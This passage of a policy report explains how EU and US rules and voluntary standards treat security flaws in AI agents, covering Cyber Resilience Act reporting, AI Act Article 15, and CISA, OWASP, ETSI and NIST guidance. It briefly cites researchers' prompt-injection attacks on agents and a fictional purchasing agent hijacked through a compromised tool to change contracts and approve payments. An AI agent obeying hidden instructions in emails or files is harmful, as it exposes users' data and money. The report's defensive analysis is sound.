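The reporting duty is the only one of these already in force. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users.

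A flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. Demonstrations by researchers don't count, so PromptArmor's attack on Cowork, Radware's on ChatGPT and Rehberger's on Antigravity would not have triggered the 24-hour reporting deadline. The rule gives the authorities early warning of attacks, but it doesn't help a user whose agent has a serious leak that nobody is yet known to have exploited.

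The reporting duty is even narrower for flaws in shared components. The old copies of Chromium in Cursor and Windsurf had flaws that attackers had already exploited elsewhere. Addleshaw Goddard explains that a manufacturer has to report such a flaw only if someone has exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. This avoids hundreds of reports about one browser bug, but the authorities won't necessarily learn which products still contain it. The manufacturer still has to deal with the flaw once the main duties apply.

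### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use or performance. Hijacking an agent with hidden instructions fits that description well. But being powerful does not make a general coding or office agent high-risk, so the rule would not cover most of the products discussed here unless someone used them for a purpose the Act lists as high-risk.

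The dates for these duties have also moved. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules. To avoid duplicate work, the European Union treats a high-risk system as meeting Article 15's cyber security rules if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and its documentation shows this.

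The second group is makers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Since August 2025, they have had to maintain adequate cyber security for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. This duty mostly targets theft, leaks and tampering, so it does little for a downstream product whose agent follows instructions in a malicious email. Makers of general-purpose models must also give companies that build on them information about the model's capabilities and limitations, which is more relevant to inherited weaknesses. A tendency to read invisible text is a limitation in the ordinary sense, but the Act doesn't explicitly require vendors to list such weaknesses individually.

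The Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act leaves open the possibility of further guidance on how the two laws fit together. A separate action plan on cyber security and AI, published on 7 July 2026, created no new duties, according to the law firm Freshfields.

### Official advice and voluntary standards

The most detailed official advice on reused parts in agents is not binding. The US cyber security agency, CISA (2026), released it on 1 May with the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from Canada, New Zealand and Britain. It advises developers to keep a registry of trusted third-party components, check that those components are up to date, and allow only approved versions of tools. It advises buyers to consult CISA's guidance on software bills of materials, which list a product's components.

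The agencies also recommend testing an agent with different tools, models and levels of access, and expanding its powers in stages. They illustrate the danger with a fictional purchasing agent whose employer reviews its permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to trust it, and an attacker who takes over a minor tool can then change contracts and approve payments. Until standards mature, the agencies would limit agents to low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. Few vendors market their agents only for such tasks, and Cowork's connection to a folder of loan documents would have exceeded this limit.

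For threat assessment, the agencies refer developers to OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks. Its list for applications built on language models includes weaknesses in the supply chain, which covers reused models and components. ETSI, a European standards body, also includes supply chain security in its baseline security requirements for AI systems. Both documents are voluntary, though a customer can require either one in a contract.

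ETSI's other work could carry more legal weight. ETSI and two other European bodies are writing roughly 41 standards for the Cyber Resilience Act. Once the EU formally cites a standard, manufacturers that follow it can presume they meet the corresponding requirements. The EU had cited none of them by 27 July 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. The revised deadline for the two core standards, on secure development and vulnerability handling, was 31 October. The vulnerability-handling standard could answer the question the draft guidance leaves open if it explained how to treat a flaw that a company knows about from an older product.

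In the United States, NIST asked for public comments on agent security in January 2026 and published a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation in February. Neither document imposes a duty. The concept paper is relevant to cases like Cowork, where the key was genuine but belonged to the wrong person.

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to give the US government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October article in Lawfare, argues that the arrangement amounts to licensing, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The administration was still refusing to release details of the framework in early November, according to The Information. The order is about models, and a review that starts only when a company has a new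 model would have missed Cowork, which ran on models Anthropic had already released.
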